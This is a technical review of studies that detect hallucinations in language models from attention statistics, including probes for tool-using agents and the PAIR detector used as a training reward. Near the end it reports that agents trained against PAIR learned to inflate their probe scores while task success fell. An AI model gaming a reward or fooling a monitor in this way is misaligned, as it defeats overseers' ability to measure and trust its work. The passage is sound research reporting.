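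Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that heads carrying well-learned associations settle during training and end up with a low trace. A high trace would then mean that further training could still change the head's attention, and an answer that relies on such heads would be less likely to have a basis in the training data. They illustrate this with an aspirin example, in which they did not measure attention. The model attends sharply to the child's weight when it calculates the dose, because weight-based dosing is common in medical text, but they suggest that the attention linking the same number to the danger of aspirin for children is still diffuse.

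The link between the trace and stability is looser than the identity suggests. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they don't measure. Which row counts as more stable also depends on the measure of sensitivity. An alternative to the trace is the largest eigenvalue of $J$, which gives the biggest change in the weights that a score change of a fixed size can cause. A row split evenly over 1,000 tokens is less stable than a row split evenly between two tokens by the trace (0.999 against 0.5), but much more stable by the largest eigenvalue (0.001 against 0.5).

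An attention sink can also produce a low trace. A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others has a trace of 0.36, so it counts as fairly settled even if it is idle.

### Does attention get sharper as a model learns?

Ostmeier and colleagues tested their hypothesis on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved at different stages of training. They ran each checkpoint on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers attached, and recorded the probability of the correct answer and the trace of every head. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they labeled the 10% of questions with the largest gain in the answer's log-probability as learned, the bottom 10% as unlearned, and the rest as a control group.

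The trace fell below the control group's in all four intervals for learned questions and stayed close to it for unlearned ones. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²), but it is small, about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is an average over all heads, so a few heads may have changed much more. The test also compares the same question at different points in training, whereas a detector compares different questions at one point. Attention can be more diffuse on one question than on another because of wording or length, regardless of how well the model has learned the answer.

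### Results without a trained probe

The simplest version of HeadEntropy averages the trace over an answer's tokens and then over all heads, and treats a higher average as a sign of error. The table gives the AUROC of this average and of three other scores that need no training. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and FEVER contains claims to check against evidence. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are.

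| Dataset | HeadEntropy | LLM-Check attention score | Mean lookback ratio | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.719 | 0.609 |
| HotpotQA | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.657 |
| MedMCQA | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.596 | 0.684 |
| FEVER | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.645 | 0.578 |
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.376 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.586 | 0.646 |

HeadEntropy has the best average and is first or second on every dataset. It loses narrowly to the lookback ratio on TriviaQA and FEVER. The differences between models are larger:

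| Model | HeadEntropy | LLM-Check attention score | Mean lookback ratio | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.499 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.516 | 0.723 |

On Llama, HeadEntropy barely beats chance, and token entropy does clearly better. On Gemma, the LLM-Check score is slightly ahead, and a score based on how hidden states change from layer to layer reaches 0.773. Three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family, which raises HeadEntropy's average. Counting each family once lowers the average to 0.69, only 0.02 above token entropy.

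Ostmeier and colleagues leave the weak result on Llama as an open question. It may be partly because Llama, unlike the Qwen3 and Gemma models, doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. They limited outputs to 768 tokens and removed truncated answers only from the training data. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no final answer, which would normally count as an error. Its attention could also differ from that of a finished answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 505 tokens on MedMCQA and 283 on TriviaQA, so it probably reached the limit more often on MedMCQA, where HeadEntropy also did better. Scoring only finished answers would show how much truncation contributes.

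### What a trained probe adds

A logistic regression can weight each head separately instead of averaging them all. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, the HeadEntropy probe reached an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.868 for a probe on hidden states and 0.818 for one on lookback ratios.

The gain is largest where the simple average fails. For Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained average was close to chance, but the trained probe scored 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. The sharpness of Llama's heads therefore contains information about errors that averaging hides. Errors may come with diffuse attention in some heads and sharp attention in others, which cancel out in the average, or a few informative heads may be outweighed by hundreds of uninformative ones.

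When the test questions came from a different dataset, the advantage of training disappeared:

| Probe | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The HeadEntropy probe held up best, but it did no better than the untrained average, so labelled examples from another task added nothing. (The paper's abstract puts the untrained average level with a transferred hidden-state probe, but the appendix gives that probe only 0.62. The figure of 0.74 fits HeadEntropy's own transferred probe.)

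### Distance from even attention

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, compares each row with one that spreads attention evenly over the same $n$ tokens. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one distribution is from another. With an even reference, it is the highest possible Shannon entropy minus the row's own entropy $H$:

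$$D = \ln n - H$$

The "rained" row has a divergence of 1.61 − 1.33 = 0.28. A higher value means sharper attention, but it also depends on the number of visible tokens. A head that puts 0.91 of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of 1.80 with 10 visible tokens and 5.98 with 1,000.

Van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer's tokens, one value per head, and trains a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The AUROC on held-out answers was as follows:

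| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The TruthfulQA results come from only 272 questions per sample. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results are identical to three decimals in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error. On HotpotQA, the score for Mistral is 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier method, but the figures for earlier methods come from another paper's experiments.

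Part of the signal is present before the model answers. For Llama on TriviaQA, a probe that used only the question's tokens scored 0.77, and one that used the answer's tokens scored 0.87. The first probe's score must reflect some property of the question, perhaps its difficulty, so that probe can't be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

The probe never selected the same head on all four datasets, which suggests that different heads matter for different tasks. Head 2 of Mistral's layer 31 came closest, with the probe selecting it on three datasets. No combination of layer and head position recurred in all three models, which is unsurprising because heads in the same position have no particular relationship across models.

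The selection may exaggerate these differences. When several heads carry similar information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads for Llama on TriviaQA raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so other heads must carry much the same information. Removing all the middle layers lowered it to 0.844.

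### Entropy when the answer has a source

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on one internal feature at a time. In Llama-2-7B, attention entropy was higher on average for hallucinated answers, clearly on HaluEval and less clearly on news summaries, but the values for right and wrong answers overlapped too much for good detection. Across two models and both datasets, classifiers that used entropy were 60% to 66% accurate, while those that used the share of attention on earlier tokens were 75% to 87% accurate. Wang and colleagues define this share as one minus the token's weight on itself, so one weight per row was more useful than the sharpness of the whole row. On datasets not used in training, the entropy classifiers were only 50% to 54% accurate.

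Among correct responses, attention entropy was higher when the model was given a retrieved text that contained the answer, presumably because the heads had more relevant tokens to attend to. An entropy threshold chosen without retrieved text could therefore mark correct answers as wrong when the model has retrieved text.

Entropy can also look very informative when the model is given a source passage. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, had three models read prepared right and wrong answers, and measured the entropy of the last answer token's attention, averaged across the heads in a layer. Without any training, high entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval questions, which came with a passage of evidence. On TruthfulQA, which has no such passage, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.60.

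Aiersilan attributes the results to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. But the best results came from the first layer, where a token's hidden state doesn't yet contain information from other tokens. Attention there can depend on which words appear and where, such as whether the answer's last word also occurs in the passage, but not on whether the passage as a whole supports the answer. The high scores may therefore reflect differences in wording between HaluEval's correct answers and its deliberately produced errors.

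### Locating the unsupported words

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which words are wrong. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, label individual tokens instead. For each token and head, they compute three features from the attention within the answer:

- Average incoming attention is the weight the token receives from itself and later tokens. They multiply each weight by the number of tokens its row covers, so that a value of 1 corresponds to an even share. Without this adjustment, it would be the sink score that SinkProbe uses.
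- Incoming entropy is high when many later tokens attend to the token about equally, and low when only a few do.
- Outgoing entropy is the normalised entropy of the token's own row.

A small transformer classifies the tokens from these features, and its final layer also uses neighbouring labels, since hallucinations often cover several words in a row. The attention comes from Llama-3-8B as it reads answers written by other models. The table gives F1 for detecting hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth. The overviews are descriptions of businesses written from structured records, like the one for The Lark.

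| Task | Ogasa and Arase | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Business overviews | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

In one summary, the writer model wrote that American national parks would be free "on April 18-19 and 25-26", although the article listed free entry on only one weekend. The detector flagged everything in this phrase except "on", and the fine-tuned model flagged none of it.

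Lookback Lens failed because it classified almost every token as supported, which is correct for most tokens. A lower threshold would have found more errors. Lookback Lens also used logistic regression rather than a transformer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the features. Removing the two entropy features while keeping the same classifier is a fairer test of them, and it lowered F1 by only 0.01 for overviews and 0.02 for summaries.

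### Sharp attention in wrong answers

Ogasa and Arase expected hallucinated text to come with attention biased towards a few tokens, while Ostmeier and colleagues predict the opposite. There is good reason to expect such bias in confident errors, because a head can attend sharply to a misleading word and the model can then give a wrong answer with high probability.

Machine translation provides the clearest cases. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes hallucinated translations in which most of the attention to the source falls on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) compares 324 hallucinated German-to-English translations with 2,882 correct ones. Attention was more concentrated in the hallucinated translations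 (0.296 versus 0.249 on the paper's measure), and it moved less from one output word to the next. Attention that stays on a few source tokens suggests that the output no longer depends on the source, because translation, unlike a short trivia answer, normally requires the model to work through the whole sentence.

Van Dijk similarly found that in language models, the most extreme divergences within an answer, such as the 99th percentile, tended to be higher in wrong answers, so the sharpest attention was more common in errors. Length could explain some of this. The divergence can't exceed $\ln n$, so longer texts allow higher extremes, and for Llama on TriviaQA the wrong answers tended to be longer. Under Van Dijk's hypothesis, wrong answers can also show either sharp attention, from misplaced confidence, or diffuse attention, from missing knowledge.

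The direction can also depend on the model. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, compared right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA and NQ-Open questions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed little or no difference in entropy, but in most of their heads, tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves. In models that describe images, the direction can vary by layer. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports that attention entropy over the image was mostly lower for real objects than for invented ones but higher in certain layers, although the differences were tiny.

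A trained probe can handle such reversals, because it can give one head a positive weight and another a negative one. Sharpness can therefore still be a useful feature, but if either direction can indicate an error, a probe's success no longer supports the claim that diffuse attention means missing knowledge. The direction can vary, so the probe needs labelled examples from the same model and a similar task, whereas an untrained average relies on one direction being right for most heads.

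The studies disagree about how well that average should work, even for the same model. Jalilifard and colleagues found the clearest difference in entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and one of the weakest in Qwen3-32B. In Ostmeier and colleagues' tests, the average trace was almost useless for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 0.80 for Qwen3-32B. The two studies used different questions and labels, and Jalilifard and colleagues calculate entropy over a head's whole attention matrix, so their measure grows with the length of the text. Computing both measures on the same answers would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or from the data.

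## What happens when earlier steps in the context are already wrong?

An agent takes its own earlier steps as input, so one mistake can lead to others. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify the oldest hospital and then find charging stations near it. A Wikipedia lookup failed at step 6, and at step 7 the agent answered from memory and got the hospital wrong. At step 8 it searched for charging stations near that hospital. The search worked and followed logically from step 7, but the final answer was wrong because the search was for the wrong place.

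A detector that only checks whether a step fits the history would probably not flag step 8. The original mistake can also be many steps earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 1,794 annotated runs of coding agents, the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a model's internals reveal wrong steps when the history already contains at least one wrong step (a contaminated prefix). Their detector, PAIR, combines hidden states with the four attention statistics.

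### Matched pairs

The data come from two benchmarks of tool-using agents, GTA and ToolBench. In each run, the agent cycles through a thought, a tool call and the tool's output for three to eight turns. The probes evaluate only the last turn. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one randomly chosen earlier turn into a plausible but wrong version and left everything else unchanged, so every run has a clean and a contaminated version with the same last turn. GTA supplied 183 runs for training and 46 for testing, and ToolBench supplied 800 and 200. Kim and colleagues recorded the internals of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

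GPT-4o-mini introduced four types of error, each in about a quarter of the runs. The examples below are invented and concern an agent that has to find the cheapest hotel for three nights.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | The thought contains a faulty inference | The agent concludes that three nights at €80 cost less than a package at €210 |
| Tool misuse | The agent calls the wrong tool or gives it wrong arguments | The agent searches for the wrong dates |
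| Observation misinterpretation | The thought misreads the tool's output | The agent takes a price per night for the total price |
| Stale memory | The turn contradicts information from elsewhere in the run | The agent keeps using €80 after a later result gave €95 |

This design isolates the effect of the history but makes the contaminated runs unrealistic. If GPT-4o-mini changes the dates in a hotel search, the tool's output still lists the prices for the original dates, and later turns continue as if the agent had made the right search. The prefix therefore usually still contains the information needed for a correct last turn. In the hospital case that information was missing, because the agent never found out which hospital was the oldest, and the next search built on the mistake. The experiments show how probes react to one wrong turn in an otherwise sound history. Judging a step in such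 a history may be easier or harder than judging one after an error has spread.

Kim and colleagues also don't explain where the incorrect last turns came from. AUROC requires both correct and incorrect turns, but the procedure keeps each run's original last turn.

### Agreement with the history

Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on clean runs and tested them after both clean and contaminated prefixes. Three probes used hidden states: the last token's in the final layer, the average over the turn's tokens, or the last token's in the final four layers. A fourth used the four attention statistics for each head in the last layer. The hidden-state probes were better after clean prefixes but lost much more accuracy after contaminated ones. Giving one probe both kinds of features didn't fix this drop.

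Their explanation is that hidden states mainly encode whether a step agrees with what came before. Next-token training rewards continuations that fit the text, whether or not the text is right. A step that agrees with a correct history is usually correct too, so a probe can use agreement as a substitute for correctness until the history contains a mistake. In the hospital case, searching near the wrong hospital agrees with the history, while looking up the hospital again to repair the mistake would contradict it.

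The results are consistent with this explanation, but they are better evidence about the probes than about the hidden states. Agreement and correctness nearly always coincide in clean runs, so training on those runs doesn't push a probe to distinguish them, even if the hidden states contain separate information about correctness. Training the same probes on runs with both fluent errors and repair turns would show whether they can learn the difference.

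On this account, attention is less affected because it reflects where the model looks for information rather than the conclusions it has reached. Kim and colleagues suggest that in a correct repair turn, attention reaches the context that matters for the task. But attention to the relevant context doesn't always distinguish right choices from wrong ones. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examines 198 cases in which models chose the wrong tool from a list. At the last token of the prompt, attention peaked on the correct tool in 80% of these cases, compared with 21% by chance. In only 10% did the correct tool receive less attention than the chosen one.

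How well attention predicts correctness also depends on when it is measured. In a separate test in *Looking Is Not Picking*, the attention margin between candidate tools predicted a correct choice with an AUROC of 0.75 at the tokens of the model's answer, but only 0.60 just before the answer began. PAIR also takes its statistics from the tokens of the turn it judges, so some of what it detects may be a trace of a decision the model has already made.

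### Fluent errors against repair turns

A stricter test separates agreement from correctness by making half of the turns fluent but wrong and the other half correct repairs. A probe that tracks agreement should prefer the wrong turns and score below chance (0.5), while one that tracks correctness should score well above it. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, the attention probe scored well above it, and the probe that used both kinds of features scored near it.

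The accounts of how Kim and colleagues built this test don't match:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix before the wrong turns | Contaminated | Clean |
| What the wrong turns do | Continue the earlier error | Waste a step, for example by repeating a search |
| Prefix before the repair turns | Contaminated | Contaminated |

If the main text is right, the test is good evidence for the paper's explanation, because every turn follows a contaminated prefix and only the turns differ. If the appendix is right, every wrong turn follows a clean prefix and every correct turn follows a contaminated one. A probe could then separate the two groups by detecting the rewritten turn, without using any information from the last turn. A hidden-state probe that gives lower scores to anything after a contaminated prefix would fall below 0.5, and an attention probe that gives higher scores would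 appear to detect repairs.

The released code or data could show which version they used. Until someone checks, the matched pairs are the safer evidence that attention stays more reliable, because the last turn and its label stay the same within each pair.

### The two-stage model

PAIR first turns the last token's hidden state $h$ into a score for agreement with the history, using logistic regression. It then freezes this first stage and gives the score $s_{bc}$ to a second logistic regression, along with a vector $a$ of attention statistics:

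$$s_{bc} = \sigma(w_1^\top h + b_1), \qquad s_{final} = \sigma(w_2^\top [a; s_{bc}] + b_2)$$

The vector $a$ holds four statistics for every head in every layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers of 28 heads, so the second stage has 3,136 attention features and one hidden-state score. For GTA, the second stage learns their weights from 366 runs, counting clean and contaminated versions separately.

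Compressing the hidden state into one number keeps its thousands of entries from dominating the attention features, as they can in a single joint probe. Kim and colleagues also say that the second stage leaves the first score unchanged after a clean prefix and corrects it after a contaminated one. However, a logistic regression gives $s_{bc}$ the same weight for every input, so it can't reduce that weight when earlier steps are wrong. It can only shift the result by an amount that depends on the attention statistics.

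Suppose the weight on $s_{bc}$ is 4 and the constant is −2. A fluent error with a first score of 0.9 and a repair turn with 0.2 would get final scores of 0.83 and 0.23 from these terms alone, which is the wrong order. If the attention statistics add −1.5 for the error and 2 for the repair, the final scores become 0.52 and 0.69. To reverse the order, the repair turn's attention term must exceed the error's by more than 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. PAIR's score on the test of fluent errors against repair turns would show whether it does, but Kim and colleagues discuss only the simpler probes on that test.

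The main text and the appendix also differ on how the first stage was trained. The main text describes training on clean runs only, which fits the stage's role as a measure of agreement. The appendix describes training on a mixture of clean and contaminated runs. In that case, the first stage may have learned something about contaminated prefixes, and $s_{bc}$ would no longer be a pure measure of agreement.

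### How well PAIR ranks steps

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct turns from incorrect ones, averaged over three random seeds. Kim and colleagues report the highest value for PAIR on both benchmarks.

| Detector | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.897 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, average over the turn | 0.885 | 0.737 |
| Four attention statistics, all layers | 0.903 | 0.777 |
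| Hidden states and attention in one probe | 0.898 | 0.760 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.875 | 0.730 |
| HeadEntropy | 0.882 | 0.756 |
| Change in hidden states across layers | 0.749 | 0.595 |
| PAIR | 0.922 | 0.813 |

On GTA, the hidden-state probe that uses four layers reached 0.908, so PAIR leads by 0.014. The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.01 for most detectors, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on just 46 runs. If the test has 92 turns, counting both versions of each run, and half of them are correct, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing all detectors on the same turns makes the comparison more precise than that, but a lead of 0.014 could still easily be due to chance. In a separate test of the four statistics, the same full PAIR model scored 0.910 on GTA and 0.824 on ToolBench.

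The lead on ToolBench is more convincing. PAIR scored 0.036 above the probe that used the same attention statistics without a hidden-state score, and the test set is more than four times as large.

Part of PAIR's advantage could come from its training data. Kim and colleagues describe training the simpler probes only on clean runs, whereas PAIR's second stage is also trained on contaminated ones. If they used these same probes in the main comparison, PAIR was the only method trained on contaminated prefixes. The results also don't separate clean from contaminated prefixes, so they can't show how much of PAIR's lead comes from the contaminated ones, which it was designed to handle.

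### New types of error

A detector for contaminated prefixes is of little use if it recognises only the types of error in its training data. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the second stage on three of the four error types and tested it on the fourth.

| Error type left out | Incorrect turns in the test | AUROC without this type | AUROC with all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
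| Observation misinterpretation | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Tool misuse | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Stale memory | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 |

Leaving out one error type lowers performance by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowers it by at most 0.032. This suggests that the attention features don't depend on the content of any one error type. The result for stale memory is very uncertain because it rests on 10 incorrect turns. Oddly, incorrect turns are also five times as common after reasoning errors as after stale memory, although the error types are about equally common.

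GPT-4o-mini wrote all four types, following similar instructions to make a subtle and plausible change to a single turn. A rewritten turn may differ in style from the agent's own turns, and the later turns don't react to it. All four types could therefore share these traces, and a detector that picks them up would pass this test without being able to handle mistakes that the agent makes itself. The test is weaker still if the first stage was trained on contaminated runs, as described in the appendix, because only the second stage's training left out the type being tested.

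### Distance from the error

All the probes became less accurate as the distance between the error and the last turn grew. On GTA, where the distance is at most four turns, the decline was mild. On ToolBench, hidden-state probes classified about 85% to 90% of turns correctly when the error was in the previous turn, and 60% to 68% when it was seven or more turns back. The accuracy of attention probes declined less, and PAIR still classified about 80% correctly at the greatest distance.

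Kim and colleagues explain this as the model settling into the mistaken version of events as more turns pass. But the intervening turns in their data are the original ones from the clean run, so they contain evidence against the mistake at least as often as evidence for it.

The effect of an error's distance is also hard to separate from the effect of run length. Runs have at most eight turns, so an error can be seven turns back only if it is in the first turn of an eight-turn run. The last turn of a run that long may be hard to judge even with a clean prefix. Even if all 200 contaminated test runs had eight turns, choosing the rewritten turn at random would put only about 29 errors at that distance. Comparing each run with its clean version at every distance would separate the two effects.

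### PAIR as a training reward

Kim and colleagues built PAIR to train agents. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the agent attempt the same task several times, here four, and makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If all four attempts fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. If one succeeds, the reward doesn't show which of its steps helped.

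PAIR instead scores every step. Attempts at the same task tend to get similar scores, though, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Kim and colleagues therefore reward a step for scoring higher than the earlier steps in the same attempt. They first pull the scores away from 0 and 1, and then compute the reward from the adjusted score $\tilde{s}_t$ and the mean of the earlier scores, $\bar{s}_{<t}$:

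$$r_t = \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(\tilde{s}_t) + 5(\tilde{s}_t - \bar{s}_{<t})\big)$$

The momentum reward for a step with an adjusted score of 0.7 is 0.86 if the earlier steps averaged 0.5, and 0.59 if they averaged 0.8.

For each kind of reward, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 steps, saved a version every 50 steps and reported the one that did best. These versions had the following success scores:

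| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| Rating of each step by GPT-4o-mini | 0.239 | 0.420 |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.137 | 0.384 |
| Four attention statistics, last layer | 0.215 | 0.347 |
| Four attention statistics, all layers | 0.222 | 0.361 |
| Change in hidden states across layers | 0.172 | 0.403 |
| PAIR, without momentum | 0.230 | 0.415 |
| PAIR, with momentum | 0.249 | 0.450 |

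PAIR with momentum did best on both benchmarks. The other probes' scores served directly as rewards, so PAIR without momentum is the fairer comparison with them. That version still did better than the outcome reward and the other probes, but slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

The attention statistics alone helped on GTA but not on ToolBench, where both versions scored below the outcome reward. The ToolBench results also show that a signal that ranks turns better doesn't always make a better reward. The all-layer attention probe had an AUROC of 0.777 and led to a success score of 0.361, while the score based on changes in hidden states had an AUROC of 0.595 and led to 0.403. One possible reason is that AUROC compares turns from all tasks, whereas GRPO compares four attempts at the same task. A probe that mostly separates easy tasks from hard ones would have a high AUROC but contribute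 little to GRPO's comparison.

PAIR's gain over the outcome reward on GTA is 0.064, or between three and four of the 53 tasks that Kim and colleagues report scoring. (At least seven of those tasks must come from outside the 46-task test split they describe.) The standard deviations across seeds are 0.042 for PAIR and 0.055 for the outcome reward. The gain on ToolBench is about the same size, but the test set is larger and the results vary less across seeds. GPT-4o-mini grades ToolBench by comparing each final answer with a reference and giving full, half or no credit, so 0.450 is the average credit rather than the share of tasks solved.

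All of these scores may be somewhat too high. Kim and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set for choosing the best saved version. If they chose it using the test tasks, each result is the highest of about ten noisy scores, which would favour rewards that make performance fluctuate. They observed such fluctuations with PAIR.

Training also gives the agent an incentive to raise its PAIR score without getting better at the task. At higher learning rates, the rewards of all attempts approached their limits within the first 100 steps, and task success fell sharply. Kim and colleagues chose a rate low enough that the agent didn't learn to fool the probe within 500 steps, though longer training would give it more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes. They kept the probe frozen after finding that retraining its second stage on the agent's new attempts didn't improve results on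 GTA.

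## What do the statistics add to other signals, what do they cost, and do they transfer?

A program that records a model's attention can also record its hidden states and output probabilities with very little extra computation, because the model already produces them. Attention statistics are therefore useful only if they improve a detector that already uses these signals. They also have to outperform much simpler signals, such as answer length.

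### Length and wording

In HaluEval, the benchmark of deliberately produced errors, correct answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences. Volodichev and colleagues found that an answer's word count separates the two with an AUROC of 0.970. HaluEval supplies 10,000 of the 14,900 answers in HaluBench, so word count alone reaches an AUROC of 0.720 there.

Before testing any detector, they kept equal numbers of supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length. This left 1,108 of the 10,000, and the score for word count fell to 0.500 on HaluEval and 0.586 on the whole filtered set. They also put answers with nearly identical sources in the same split, so that a probe couldn't benefit from seeing a test document in training.

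Length can also signal errors in answers that models write without being told to make mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. This is a particular concern for attention statistics because most of them change with the number of visible tokens. In models that describe images, *HaloProbe* (2026) finds that averaged attention to the image predicts invented objects poorly because of confounding, but the patterns of individual layers and heads are still informative.

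### Attention features compared with other signals

Volodichev and colleagues tested four Qwen3 readers (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on three benchmarks: the questions in RAGTruth, the filtered HaluBench, and TRIVIA+, the benchmark introduced in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Each of the 12 combinations has its own probes, all logistic regressions, which use one or more of these feature sets:

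- seven cheap attention features, averaged over a few heads
- sink features (each head's largest sink scores, as in SinkProbe), compressed to 64 numbers
- hidden states from one middle layer, also compressed to 64 numbers
- nine features of the output probabilities, such as the lowest probability of any answer token

The table gives the AUROC with the 4-billion-parameter reader. The first two rows use only the text of the answer.

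| Features | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.702 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| Word frequencies | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Output probabilities | 0.793 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Seven attention features | 0.838 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states and seven attention features | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.806 |
| Sink features | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.801 |
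| Hidden states and sink features | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |

On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, the seven attention features do about as well as a word-frequency classifier that never sees the source. On RAGTruth they do much better than wording or length, so they must contain information about the answers beyond those two. The sink features do far better on HaluBench and TRIVIA+, but they cover every head and give the probe nine times as many inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that sinks are more informative than sharpness.

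The readers' internals also predicted whether an answer was supported better than their own verdicts did. When asked directly, the smallest reader did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.50), but a probe on its hidden states and sink features scored 0.80 to 0.87. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of nine larger models used as judges, beat every probe on RAGTruth (AUROC 0.909). On HaluBench and TRIVIA+ it scored 0.859 and 0.786, below the scores in the last row of the table. The probes were trained on at least 2,263 labelled examples per benchmark, whereas the judges needed labels only to choose a prompt and a threshold.

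### How solid are the gains?

In all 12 combinations of benchmark and reader, the feature set with the highest F1 included attention features. But six of the nine sets include them, so many of these wins could be due to chance. If all sets were equally good and the 12 results were independent, a set with attention features would come first every time with probability (2/3)¹², or just under 1%. However, the four readers judge the same test answers, so their results are related. If their results always agreed, there would be only three independent results, and the probability would be 30%. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 0.671 against 0.670 on TRIVIA+ with the largest reader.

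Volodichev and colleagues therefore tested the gains in F1 directly. They resampled the test answers 100,000 times, keeping related answers together, and adjusted the p-values for the 12 combinations. The table shows the number of readers, out of four, for which an addition significantly improved F1.

| Added features | Features already in the detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
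|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attention features | Output probabilities | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven attention features | Hidden states | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven attention features | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink features | Hidden states | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Six of the 12 combinations had at least one significant gain, and no addition significantly lowered F1. Four had a significant gain when the detector already had hidden states. The seven features gave no significant gain when the detector had both hidden states and output probabilities, and Volodichev and colleagues didn't test sink features in that setting.

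The gains on RAGTruth depend partly on the threshold. With the smallest reader, adding the seven features to hidden states raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637, but AUROC only from 0.864 to 0.871. The detector ranked the answers only slightly better, and the larger change in F1 came from where the threshold divided them.

The sink features' gain on HaluBench is more convincing because both measures improved. With the largest reader, F1 rose from 0.742 to 0.791 and AUROC from 0.846 to 0.881. However, the hidden states come from one layer and the sink features from all layers, so some of the gain may come from covering more layers, which a probe on hidden states from several layers could also do.

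### The features that survived selection

The seven features come from induction heads, which help a model copy. If "Santa Barbara" appears in the source and the model has just written "Santa" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Barbara" because it followed "Santa" last time. Volodichev and colleagues found these heads without labels by giving each reader sequences of 64 random tokens repeated twice and measuring how much attention each head put on the token to be copied.

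They started with 22 features, averaged over the strongest induction heads, and removed one at a time. The table shows what remained.

| Statistic | Summaries over the answer that they kept |
|---|---|
| Peak | mean, standard deviation, maximum |
| Effective support | minimum |
| Normalised entropy | mean, standard deviation |
| Weight on the first token | mean |
| Lookback ratio | none |
| Weight on the preceding token | none |
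| Weight of a token on itself | none |

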